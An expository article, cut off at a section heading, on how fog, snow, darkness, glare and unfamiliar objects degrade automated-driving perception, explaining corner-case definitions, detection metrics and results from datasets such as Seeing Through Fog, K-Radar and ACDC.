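# How weather, lighting, new sensors and unusual objects degrade driving perception, and how the CODA corner-case dataset measures it

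## What differs between training data and the road, and how the loss is measured

In automated driving, perception software uses sensor readings to identify what surrounds the vehicle, such as other cars, people, kerbs and objects in the lane. Engineers build most of it with machine learning. They record many hours of driving, pay people to label the objects in the recordings, and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. The model tends to perform worse on roads that differ from the recordings. The difference can come from fog, darkness, a new camera, or an object that nobody had labelled. Researchers have built many datasets to measure how much performance drops, including CODA, a collection of unusual objects on real roads.

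### From sensor to planner

Sensors come first. Cameras have the highest resolution but give no accurate measure of depth. Lidar times reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, and many vehicles also carry radar, which does something similar with radio waves. A neural network then processes each frame. If the network is a detector, it draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class name and a confidence number. If it is a semantic segmentation model, it gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or person. Later stages throw away boxes of low confidence, link the rest across frames, and pass a list of objects with positions and speeds to the planning software, which chooses a path and a speed. In this modular design the planner works from the list, so an obstacle missing from the list has no effect on braking or steering. (Some newer systems train one network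 all the way from camera image to driving command, and there the list may not exist as a separate product.)

Most detectors are closed-world, meaning they can only output the classes in their training labels. If those classes don't include mattresses, a mattress on the motorway gets either no box or a box with the wrong label. Open-world detectors can also output "unknown". *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of camera, lidar and radar methods by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, describes an early lidar version by Wong and colleagues that first assigns points to the known classes and then processes the remaining points separately.

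### Covariate and semantic shift

Each sensor reading $x$, such as a camera image, has correct labels $y$. The training set is a sample from a joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, which gives how often each combination of reading and labels occurs in the recordings. Distribution shift means that $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$ differs from $p_{\text{road}}(x, y)$, the corresponding distribution on the road. The shift is natural when the difference arises in the world, as at nightfall, rather than from image editing.

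The two most important differences here are covariate shift, where the input looks different but the kinds of object stay the same, and semantic shift, where the scene contains a kind of object that the training labels did not cover. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines both using density, meaning how much training data lies near a given point. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training set, with marginal distributions $P_X$ over inputs and $P_Y$ over labels. A new observation $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ is a corner case if and only if $P(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$.

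It is a covariate corner case if

$$P_X(\tilde{x}) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P_Y(\tilde{y}) > 0.$$

Suppose a model has trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street images from German cities in normal weather, and then receives an image of a street in dense fog. The cars and pedestrians in it belong to labeled classes, but no training image looks like the foggy scene as a whole.

A semantic corner case has three conditions, because the novelty sits in one part of the image:

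$$P_Y(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \quad P_X(\tilde{x}_{\text{part}}) \approx 0, \quad P_X(\tilde{x}_{\text{whole}}) > 0.$$

A bear on a sunny residential street is an example. The street is ordinary, but the pixels showing the bear and the label "bear" are both outside the training data. Schmidt and colleagues also include unfamiliar variants of a familiar class in this kind, such as a very oddly shaped vehicle. The two kinds can occur together, as with a bear in fog, and then $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are both near zero.

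The weak point of this definition is the sign $\approx$. No two camera images match pixel for pixel, so taken literally, the definition gives every new photograph probability zero in the training set and makes every frame a corner case. Anyone who applies it has to estimate a smoothed density and choose a cutoff. Schmidt and colleagues do this by comparing a network's internal features for the new image with its features for the training images. Their method separates thick fog from clear weather far better than it separates thin fog from clear weather. Under this definition, then, an image can be more or less of a corner case, which seems right for weather.

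### Five levels of corner case, and an objection to them

Earlier definitions started from examples. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, required "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location", which leaves open who or what should have done the predicting. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, then filled out a scheme of five levels, in order of how hard they expected detection to be:

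- **Pixel level.** Dead pixels after the camera falls, a leaf on the windscreen, or overexposure at the end of a tunnel.
- **Domain level.** A large change in appearance or surroundings, such as heavy snow, a rainy night, or a trip from continental Europe to Britain, where everyone drives on the left.
- **Object level.** Something unfamiliar in the scene. The bear is their example, and so is a person crossing with a wheeled walking frame.
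- **Scene level.** Familiar objects in an unusual place (a tree across the road after a storm) or in unusual numbers (a demonstration).
- **Scenario level.** A pattern that unfolds over several frames, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked construction trailer.

These levels describe cameras. Heidecker and colleagues extended them to lidar and radar. Their version puts hardware faults, such as a broken lens or a laser error, on a separate level from physical effects, such as dirt on the lens. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) builds on this version.

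Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "corner case". Bogdoll and colleagues use the term interchangeably with "anomaly". *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) defines a corner case as an object whose parent class (vehicle or pedestrian) was in the training data but which looks unlike the examples there. It counts traffic cones as "out-of-distribution" because its training set had nothing like them. Schmidt and colleagues would class both as semantic corner cases, and CODA has its own criteria. Corner-case results from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking what each paper collected.

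Schmidt and colleagues make the more basic objection that such lists classify situations by what seems difficult to a human driver, regardless of what a given model has trained on. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour jam among their scene-level anomalies, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant human supervision operate only in jams. (Schmidt works at BMW.) Under the density definition, a jam is a corner case if the model's training set contains no jams, but not if it contains thousands.

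Most of the old levels can still be translated into types of shift. Pixel and domain cases become covariate shift, and object cases become semantic shift. A known object in an unusual place is a corner case only if the model's output depends on location. The scenario level is hard to translate because it includes dangers that no sensor has recorded yet, such as a child hidden behind a parked car.

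Fog stops being a corner case once it is in the training data, so a fixed test set can measure different things for different models. For a model trained on clear days, the score on 1,000 foggy images measures how much accuracy survives on unfamiliar input. For a later model with foggy drives in its training data, the score on the same images measures ordinary performance in fog. Both scores are useful, but a rise from one to the other may come from a better method or simply from wider training data. The same problem applies to an unusual object, which is novel only until somebody labels enough examples of it. Separating the two explanations requires knowing the training set, which outsiders often cannot inspect for commercial systems and for models trained on images gathered from the web.

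### IoU, precision, recall, AP, AR and mIoU

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box is close enough to the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box $B_p$ and the annotated box $B_{gt}$ divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B_p \cap B_{gt}|}{|B_p \cup B_{gt}|}$$

Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes offset horizontally by 20 pixels share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. For 3D boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area.

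The scorer then sets an overlap threshold, such as 0.5. A predicted box whose overlap with an annotated object of the same class reaches the threshold is a true positive (TP). Any other predicted box, including a second box on the same object, is a false positive (FP). An annotated object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of annotated objects found.

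Precision and recall both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts. A lower cutoff lets in more boxes, so recall can only rise or stay the same, and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes the common method, which takes the precision at 101 levels of recall from 0 to 1, using at each level the best precision available at that recall or higher, and averages these values. The method repeats this at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. Detection papers borrow this rule from COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, and also average over the object classes. A false box with high confidence lowers AP much more than one with very low confidence.

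Average recall (AR) does not measure precision. It is the share of annotated objects the detector finds, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. Suppose an image has four objects, and the detector's best boxes for them have IoUs of 0.92, 0.63, 0.40 and 0 (no box).

| IoU thresholds | Objects found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 to 0.90 (six thresholds) | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
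| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Recall is 0.5 at threshold 0.5 and 0.25 at threshold 0.75. Average recall (AR) is (3 × 0.50 + 6 × 0.25 + 0) / 10 = 0.30. The box with IoU 0.40 counts as a miss at every threshold, although it may well have covered enough of the obstacle to make a car brake.

False boxes lower AR only when they crowd out correct ones under a limit on boxes per image, which *Visual Semantic Information Pursuit* (2019) says is commonly 1, 10 or 100. A detector that puts a hundred boxes on every frame could therefore get a respectable AR and still be useless to a planner. AR can also be class-agnostic, in which case a box around a bear counts even if it is labeled "dog".

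The standard score for semantic segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Each class gets an IoU, calculated from its pixels across the whole test set. If a model labels 800 person pixels correctly, misses 200 and wrongly labels 300 others as person, the IoU for "person" is 800/1,300, or 0.62. The mIoU is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Within a class, a single near pedestrian outweighs many distant ones because it fills more pixels.

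### Points and relative drops

Papers usually print these scores multiplied by 100, and report a loss either in percentage points (the starting score minus the final score) or as a relative drop (that difference divided by the starting score). The choice can change which model looks worse. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to the Cityscapes images at three densities. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives the corresponding visibilities as 600, 300 and 150 metres. Schmidt and colleagues tested two segmentation models on Foggy Cityscapes, both trained on the clear images. Between the thinnest and the thickest fog, the mIoU of P2F fell from 75.79 to 68.49, and that of U3HS from 58.81 to 51.89. P2F lost more in points (7.3 against 6.9), but U3HS lost more in relative terms (11.8% against 9.6%) because its starting score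 was lower.

Relative drops become misleading when scores are low. A fall from 4 to 2, for example, is a 50% loss but only two points. Both relative and absolute losses are hard to interpret without the starting score.

### Train on A, test on A and on B

To measure shift, researchers nearly always train a model on data from condition A, test it on fresh data from A and on data from B, and report the difference in scores. But A and B can also differ in how hard their objects are to detect, how people labelled them, and how the results are scored, so the change in condition may not explain the whole difference.

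Object difficulty is the easiest of these to overlook. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced *BDD100K*, a dataset of 100,000 dashcam videos from the United States. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each of three sets of 30,000 images and tested each detector on daytime and non-daytime images.

| Training images | AP, daytime test | AP, non-daytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
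| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The top row is the basic design, and it gives a loss of 7.0 points, or 23% in relative terms. Training on daytime images explains only part of that loss, because the detector trained on non-daytime images reached only 25.3 on the same test. The mismatch between training and test data accounts for 1.7 points (or 2.4, measured against the mixture), and the other 5.3 remain when the training data match the test. Images taken outside daytime are harder for this detector, since even the version trained on the mixture, which included night images, scored 3.5 points lower on them. The detector dates from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but the same subtraction applies to any later result.

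*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for natural distribution shift, makes this a rule by holding the test set fixed and varying the training data. One can train a model on B or, since labelled data from B are usually scarce, on a mixture that includes B, and then test it on B. In its task of finding wheat heads in field photographs, a model trained without the new countries scored 49.6 on them, and one trained on a mixture scored 63.3. The 13.7-point difference is due to the shift, not to harder test images.

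The control is imperfect because one training set may be better to learn from than another. Yu and colleagues ran the same experiment with city streets against other scenes. On non-city images, the detector trained on city images scored 26.5 and the one trained on non-city images scored 24.3, so the measured loss from the shift is negative. A likely reason is that city images contain more objects to learn from, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

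Differences in scoring rules are easier to deal with, as long as someone checks for them. The older rule, from the early detection benchmark Pascal VOC, accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the COCO rule averages over ten thresholds. In the four-object example, the same boxes give a recall of 0.50 at the 0.5 threshold and an AR of 0.30 under the COCO rule. If A's score comes from one rule and B's from the other, part of the apparent loss comes from the difference in rules.

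Differences in labeling lower scores the most, in part because every dataset has its own conventions. Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, compared three driving datasets and found 8 object classes in Cityscapes, 24 in nuImages and 3 in Waymo's. Cityscapes draws separate boxes around a cyclist and the bicycle, while the other two draw one box around both but assign it different classes. A detector trained on Cityscapes that reproduces its labeling perfectly will therefore lose points for every cyclist in Waymo's images. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a loss in performance into parts due to harder examples, unseen examples and a changed relation between input and label. The lost points for cyclists would count as a changed relation, although nothing on the road has changed.

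Labels can also be missing. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers re-label KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset. At least eleven people judged the class of each object. The number of boxes rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the added boxes marked small or partly hidden objects, and some lay in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked "don't care". *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a similar result from a hand check of 97 KITTI images, which increased the number of boxes by a net 68.7%. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars.

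Penquitt and colleagues then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. RT-DETR-L, trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 AP to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" boxes were on real objects. The order of these two models reversed on KITTI, although the paper describes model rankings as largely stable across its four datasets. RT-DETR-L lost 51 points even though the weather, streets and camera were the same in both tests, which is seven times the day-to-night loss in BDD100K.

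## Cameras, lidar and radar in fog and snow: the Seeing Through Fog dataset

Fog causes a covariate shift for every sensor on a vehicle, but the shift is much larger for some than for others. At a visibility of 50 metres, a camera image is pale and low in contrast, lidar measures little beyond 25 metres, and radar works almost as well as in clear air. Most automated vehicles combine several sensors so that one can make up for another, but the software that combines them has trouble when fog degrades them unequally. The best-known measurements come from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded on winter roads in northern Europe.

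### Contrast in the camera image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light on its way from an object to the camera leaves its path, and droplets redirect daylight and headlamp light into the lens. The usual model of a pixel's brightness in fog is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object, and $\alpha$ is the attenuation per metre. Two surfaces at the same distance, with clear-air brightnesses $J_1$ and $J_2$, differ by only $(J_1 - J_2)\,t$ in the foggy image. Contrast therefore falls exponentially with distance.

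Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, or about $3/\alpha$. When visibility is 50 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.06 per metre. In such fog, an object 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast, one at 30 metres keeps 17%, and one at 50 metres keeps 5%.

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, checked this model in a fog chamber with a visibility of 50 to 60 metres. They photographed targets that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, lit only by the car's high beams. The measured brightness followed the exponential curve from 9 metres outward. Closer targets were not fully inside the headlamp beam. A car at 30 metres is faint under these conditions, but it still has an outline that a detector can often use.

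### Two-way loss and false returns in lidar

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. The received power from a target at range $R$ is

$$P_{\text{fog}} = e^{-2\alpha R}\, P_{\text{clear}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.06$ and $R = 30$ metres, the exponent is −3.6, so about 2.7% of the clear-air signal remains. The figure is 30% at 10 metres and 0.25% at 50 metres. This loss is in addition to the weakening with the square of the distance, which also happens in clear air.

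A stronger laser helps surprisingly little. The receiver registers an echo only if it rises above a noise floor $n$. In the model that Bijelic and colleagues fitted to their chamber measurements, with clear-air intensity $L$ and receiver gain $g$, the greatest measurable distance is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{1}{2\alpha} \ln\frac{L + g}{n}$$

Doubling $L + g$ adds $\ln 2/(2\alpha)$, which is less than 6 metres at a visibility of 50 metres.

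Droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models the received signal as the sum of an echo from the solid object, weakened as described above, and an echo from the fog in front of it. The fog echo peaks close to the sensor. If it is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar records a point in empty air and the object is missing from the point cloud. In the paper's example, this happens to an object 30 metres away.

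In fog, a lidar beam that hits something solid at moderate range usually gives the right distance, while a beam into open space often gives a false point where it reflects off the fog. One scene from Hahner and colleagues has a hill on the left of the road and open ground on the right, and the false points appear only on the right. Their lidar can record both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. The last echoes include fewer false points from fog, but still many.

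### Snowflakes and wet roads

Snowflakes are large and sparse compared with fog droplets, so a given beam may hit one or miss them all. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models each flake as an opaque sphere that blocks part of the beam. The strength of the flake's echo is proportional to the share of the beam it covers and inversely proportional to the square of its distance. Suppose a flake 5 metres away covers 2% of a beam, and the other 98% reaches an equally reflective surface at 50 metres. The flake's echo is then about twice as strong as the surface's. If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo, it records a point at 5 metres, while a neighbouring beam that misses every flake measures the surface correctly.

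Snowfall usually also leaves water on the road. A thin film of water acts partly as a mirror and reflects the laser light away from the sensor, so much of the road surface is missing from the point cloud. Hahner and colleagues found that wet roads were the main cause of missing road points in Seeing Through Fog.

### Why radar gets through

Automotive lidar uses laser light with a wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres, which is shorter than the diameter of a typical fog droplet, and droplets scatter it strongly. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the diameter of a droplet, so it passes through fog with little scattering.

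Radar's drawback is its coarse resolution. The radar on the Seeing Through Fog car had an angular resolution of 1°, which at 50 metres is 87 centimetres, or about half the width of a car. One pixel of the car's camera covered about 2 centimetres at that distance. The radar also scanned in a flat plane, so it did not measure height, and it returned at most 100 targets per measurement.

### Ten thousand kilometres of winter driving

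Bijelic and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz, Ulm University, Princeton and the company Algolux, drove a test car 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland on two trips, in February and December 2019. The car carried a pair of colour cameras, two roof-mounted lidars with 64 and 32 scan lines, a radar, a thermal camera, a weather station and a road-friction sensor. It also had a gated camera, which fires a near-infrared flash and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light scattered back by nearby fog arrives before the shutter opens, so the camera doesn't record most of it.

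Annotators labelled the weather in one frame for every ten seconds of driving. They called fog light when visibility fell below 1 km and dense when it fell below 100 metres. Where fog came with snow or rain, they labelled the frame snowy or rainy. Dense fog was rare, even on a route chosen for bad weather. The published counts are about 1,000,000 clear frames, 375,000 with snow, 22,200 with rain, 21,800 with light fog and 10,060 with dense fog. From these the team drew object boxes on about 5,500 clear frames, 4,000 with snow or rain, and 1,000 with each kind of fog. The dense-fog frames contain 1,841 cars.

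The bad-weather scores are probably higher than they would be on the road because of two labelling choices. Annotators drew boxes using camera images and lidar and radar points, so a car that fog hid from all three sensors received no box, and missing it did not lower a detector's score. The team also discarded frames with sensor failures, including those where snow or dirt had covered a sensor.

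### Detection scores by sensor and weather

Bijelic and colleagues trained all the detectors in the table below only on clear-weather recordings and tested them on recordings from different places. The single-sensor detectors all use the design of SSD, a fast image detector from 2016. The scores are AP for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels, which depend on how small or hidden a car is.

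| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow/rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.75 | 78.52 | 78.25 | 74.38 |
| Gated camera only | 61.95 | 69.64 | 66.76 | 61.31 |
| Lidar only | 57.32 | 54.82 | 25.24 | 52.26 |
| Radar only | 8.54 | 13.24 | 13.57 | 10.95 |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and lidar) | 58.71 | 52.51 | 26.29 | 51.91 |
| Frustum PointNet (camera and lidar) | 75.89 | 76.88 | 73.62 | 74.34 |
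| Late fusion, four sensors | 78.02 | 78.65 | 68.46 | 75.28 |
| Deep fusion, four sensors | 80.31 | 81.08 | 77.28 | 79.09 |
| Deep fusion with entropy, four sensors | 85.57 | 87.99 | 81.49 | 83.71 |

Lidar's score falls by 32 points, or 56%, from clear weather to dense fog. For easy cars the loss is 44 points. In snow and rain it is only about 5 points, which is consistent with snow disturbing some beams while fog weakens all of them.

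The camera and radar scores go up in fog. Bijelic and colleagues attribute this to easier scenes, because with fewer cars on the road and larger gaps between them, fewer cars are hidden behind others. The missing labels for cars that annotators could not see may also contribute. Since the camera detector is scored only on cars that annotators could still see, its steady score does not show that the camera sees as far in fog as in clear air. All the sensors recorded the same foggy scenes, and the camera detector did no worse in them, so harder scenes are unlikely to explain the fall in the lidar score.

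Radar scores very low in every weather condition. Fog barely affects it, but this radar's resolution is too coarse to fit a tight box around a car.

### Why fusion fails when one sensor fails

In dense fog, the late-fusion detector scored almost 10 points lower than the camera-only detector, even though it used the same camera images plus data from lidar, radar and the gated camera.

In clear weather, a car that appears in the image nearly always appears in the lidar points too. A network trained only on such scenes can learn to treat agreement between the sensors as the sign of a car, and missing lidar points as evidence of an empty road. In fog, the camera still shows the car, but the lidar shows nothing or false points a few metres ahead. This weakens the combined evidence for the car, even though the camera recorded it well. Darkness instead degrades the camera image and doesn't affect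 the lidar.

How much a design's score drops depends on where it uses lidar. AVOD-FPN favours candidate boxes full of lidar points during training, and its score falls to 26.29, about the level of lidar alone. Frustum PointNet starts from boxes in the camera image and then uses the lidar points inside them, and its score drops by just over 2 points.

Bijelic and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the network a measure of how much information each sensor delivers at each place. They project every sensor's readings into the camera's view, take patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and compute the entropy of each patch:

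$$\rho = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the patch with value $i$. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of zero, and a patch with many different values has a high one. The network turns the entropy into multipliers between 0 and 1 and scales each sensor's features by them, at several stages of processing. During training the team also switched off sensors at random, with probability 0.5, and set their entropy to zero. In this way the network could learn to ignore an empty stream without ever seeing fog.

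The full network has the best score in every column, but the evidence that entropy makes it robust to fog is mixed. At this difficulty level, the entropy input adds more in clear weather (5.3 points) than in dense fog (4.2), though for the hardest cars the gain is larger in fog, 2.8 points against 1.6. Most of the improvement over late fusion in dense fog, from 68.46 to 77.28, comes from exchanging features between the sensors throughout the network, before the entropy input is added.

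In a test reported in the supplement, removing lidar from the full network raised its dense-fog score by about 6 points, so the network was still giving weight to data that made its detections worse. This is perhaps unsurprising, because entropy measures variety and scattered false points are highly varied. Removing the gated camera lowered the score by about 6 points. For cars in the easy category in dense fog, the plain camera detector scored marginally higher (87.89) than the full four-sensor network (87.68).

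### How much of the loss training can recover

A lidar detector trained on clear-weather data can fail in fog because the point cloud differs from its training data, which more varied training could fix, or because the points on the car are missing, which training could not fix. The clean way to separate these causes is to train a second detector on foggy recordings, as Yu and colleagues did with night images. There is too little labelled fog data for that, so researchers have simulated fog.

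Hahner and colleagues simulate fog by altering each point in a real clear-weather point cloud. They weaken the point's echo by a factor of $e^{-2\alpha R}$ and compute the strongest echo that the fog in front of it would produce. If the fog's echo is stronger, they move the point to where that echo peaks, with some random scatter. Otherwise, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. They trained five lidar detectors on Seeing Through Fog's clear frames with simulated fog added, its density varying randomly from no fog to fog that limits visibility to 50 metres. They then tested the detectors on the real foggy frames. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at a 3D overlap threshold of 0.5.

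| Detector | Clear test, clear training | Dense fog, clear training | Dense fog, simulated fog in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 46.00 | 47.38 |
| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 45.03 | 47.99 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 42.99 | 44.01 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 38.15 | 42.75 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 35.23 | 39.14 |

All five improve by 1.0 to 4.6 points, and their clear-weather scores hardly change. But the training recovers only 3% to 13% of the 31 to 39 points lost. The results for pedestrians are less consistent, and PV-RCNN does slightly worse when trained with simulated fog than without it. The test set has only 28 cyclists, too few to conclude anything about them.

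The simplest explanation is that most of the loss comes from missing signal. In the same experiments, Hahner and colleagues also deleted every point that did not appear in both the strongest and the last echo, assuming they were noise. This raised PV-RCNN's score only from 46.00 to 46.18, so false points are probably a small part of the problem. Neither result is conclusive, because the simulation may differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector, and the filter leaves any false point that appears in both echoes.

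Training on simulated fog can also make a detector worse. When Bijelic and colleagues retrained their lidar-only detector with a cruder simulation, its dense-fog score rose from 25.24 to 26.06, but its clear-weather score fell from 57.32 to 49.97. They attribute the drop to the simulation deleting so many lidar points that the network learned to predict cars where there were no points, which produced more false boxes. Retraining helped the four-sensor network more, raising its dense-fog score by 3.2 and lowering its clear-weather score by 1.7.

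Snow is a milder case than fog. Hahner and colleagues added simulated flakes and wet roads to every tenth training frame and tested seven detectors on 1,404 real frames with heavy snowfall. A frame counted as heavy if a noise filter found at least 80 snow points in a box 10 metres long in front of the car. PV-RCNN scored 45.36 in clear weather and 39.69 in heavy snow. Training with the simulation raised its snow score to 41.79, recovering 2.1 of the 5.7 points lost, or more than a third. The other six detectors gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points. These scores use a stricter overlap rule than the fog experiments, so they are not directly comparable. PV-RCNN recovered a larger share of its loss than detectors did in fog, which makes sense if many beams still reach the target car in snow and the detector mainly has to cope with clutter around it.

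Training has to match the weather quite closely. When PV-RCNN trained on simulated fog instead of simulated snow, it scored 38.19 in heavy snow, lower than with no simulation. Filtering out the snowflakes before detection did not help either (38.57), because the filter also removed points that weren't snow.

### Radar datasets and fusion since 2020

If fog removes the lidar signal, better training can't recover it, so the information has to come from another sensor. Research has therefore moved towards radar, which first required labelled radar data. *RADIATE* (Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2020) provides three hours of annotated radar images with more than 200,000 labelled road users, some of them in fog and snowfall. The radar rotated 360° and produced an overhead image of the surroundings, again without height.

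*K-Radar* (2022) added height to the radar data. It has 35,000 frames from a "4D" radar, alongside lidar and camera data, in fog, rain, snow and clear weather, with 93,300 labelled objects up to 120 metres away. *Enhanced K-Radar* (2023) lists the four dimensions as range, horizontal angle, vertical angle and Doppler shift, which gives the speed towards or away from the sensor. Experiments with the dataset confirmed that height matters for 3D detection with radar.

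K-Radar is now a common test for sensor fusion. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, convert camera, lidar and radar features into one shared format, so the network can combine whichever sensors are working in each patch of the scene. At an overlap of 0.5, they report an AP of 73.6% for 3D boxes and 87.2% for boxes seen from above, improvements of 20.1% and 9.7% over earlier methods. They also report better results than earlier fusion methods when a sensor degrades or fails, but the overall averages don't show how much the score drops in those cases.

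A bigger reason for caution with such scores is that many evaluations of lidar-radar fusion have the same types of weather in the training and test sets, as *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out. A high score in fog then shows how well a method works in fog after training on it. Bijelic and colleagues studied the harder problem of how a network performs in weather it has never seen, which few of the newer results address.

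Snow or rain on the camera lens, unlike fog in the air, can spoil some parts of the image and leave others usable. *RAF* (2026) addresses this problem with a network that combines camera, lidar and radar. Earlier fusion methods for bad weather learned their confidence in each part of the image only indirectly, from whether the final detection boxes were right. *RAF* trains that confidence directly, pixel by pixel, and leaves the lidar and radar parts of the network unchanged.

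Partial failure of this kind is a problem for systems that can only switch a sensor on or off. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a water droplet that spoils one patch of the camera image. Such a system must either discard the good pixels or let the bad ones into the combined picture. Tao, Jin and colleagues train a network on eight kinds of artificial camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault, with a map of exactly where each fault lies. The network learns to estimate such a map for new inputs and gives the damaged regions less weight. This improves driving scores when either sensor or both are damaged, but they tested it only in the CARLA simulator, with faults they designed themselves.

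*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) studied vehicles that share sensor data with each other and found large gains in fog and rain when radar replaced degraded lidar. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, with a check on recorded truck data.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can judge the state of the sensors. It has more than 13,000 questions about K-Radar scenes. Some ask how well a given object shows up in the camera, lidar or radar view, and others ask which of the three is the most reliable for that object. The models often got these questions wrong. Many chose cautious actions such as slowing down, but they were poor at identifying where the danger was.

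## The same streets in fog, rain, snow and at night: the ACDC dataset

Darkness degrades camera images but not lidar, which sends out its own light. The best-known measurements of this effect on cameras come from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. It pairs images of Swiss streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness with images of the same streets on clear days. Its main task is semantic segmentation.

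### Few photons, long exposures

A camera pixel counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average during an exposure, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The electronics add an error of their own, the read noise $\sigma$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so the noise is 1% of the brightness. On an unlit road the same pixel might collect 25 photons. With a read noise of 3, the ratio falls to 4.3 and the noise is 23% of the brightness, which can hide the difference between a dark coat and dark asphalt. Brightening the image afterwards doesn't help, because it multiplies both the signal and the noise.

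A longer exposure reduces noise by collecting more light, but it also blurs anything that moves while the shutter is open. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a cyclist crosses ten metres ahead at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's image moves half a pixel in 1/1,000 of a second and 17 pixels in 1/30 of a second. Exposure times at night are a compromise between noise and blur, so night images often have both.

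Headlamps light only part of the scene, and their light weakens with the square of the distance. A pedestrian at 60 metres receives a quarter of the light that falls on one at 30 metres. An oncoming lamp can be more than 100,000 times as bright as the unlit verge beside it, while an ordinary sensor covers a range of a few thousand to one in a single exposure. Exposing for the verge therefore turns the lamp and its surroundings solid white, while exposing for the lamp turns the verge black. Training a model cannot recover detail from pixels that are fully white or black, though some automotive cameras widen the range by combining several exposures.

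### Glare and drops on the glass

A low sun or an oncoming headlamp also reduces contrast in parts of the image far from the light source. Light scatters inside the lens and off dust on the glass, adding a veil of brightness $G$ to the picture. If two neighbouring surfaces have brightnesses of 20 and 10, one is twice as bright. With $G = 90$, the camera measures 110 and 100, a difference of only 10%. In the fog equation the added light grows with distance, whereas glare can hide a pedestrian five metres away.

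A raindrop on the lens or windscreen is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a large soft blob. It also bends light like a small lens, so the blob shows a blurred, displaced view of another part of the scene. The blob stays in the same place in the image until a wiper or the airflow clears the drop, and it can hide any object behind it. At night, wet asphalt adds mirror images of lamps.

### Recording and labelling each street twice

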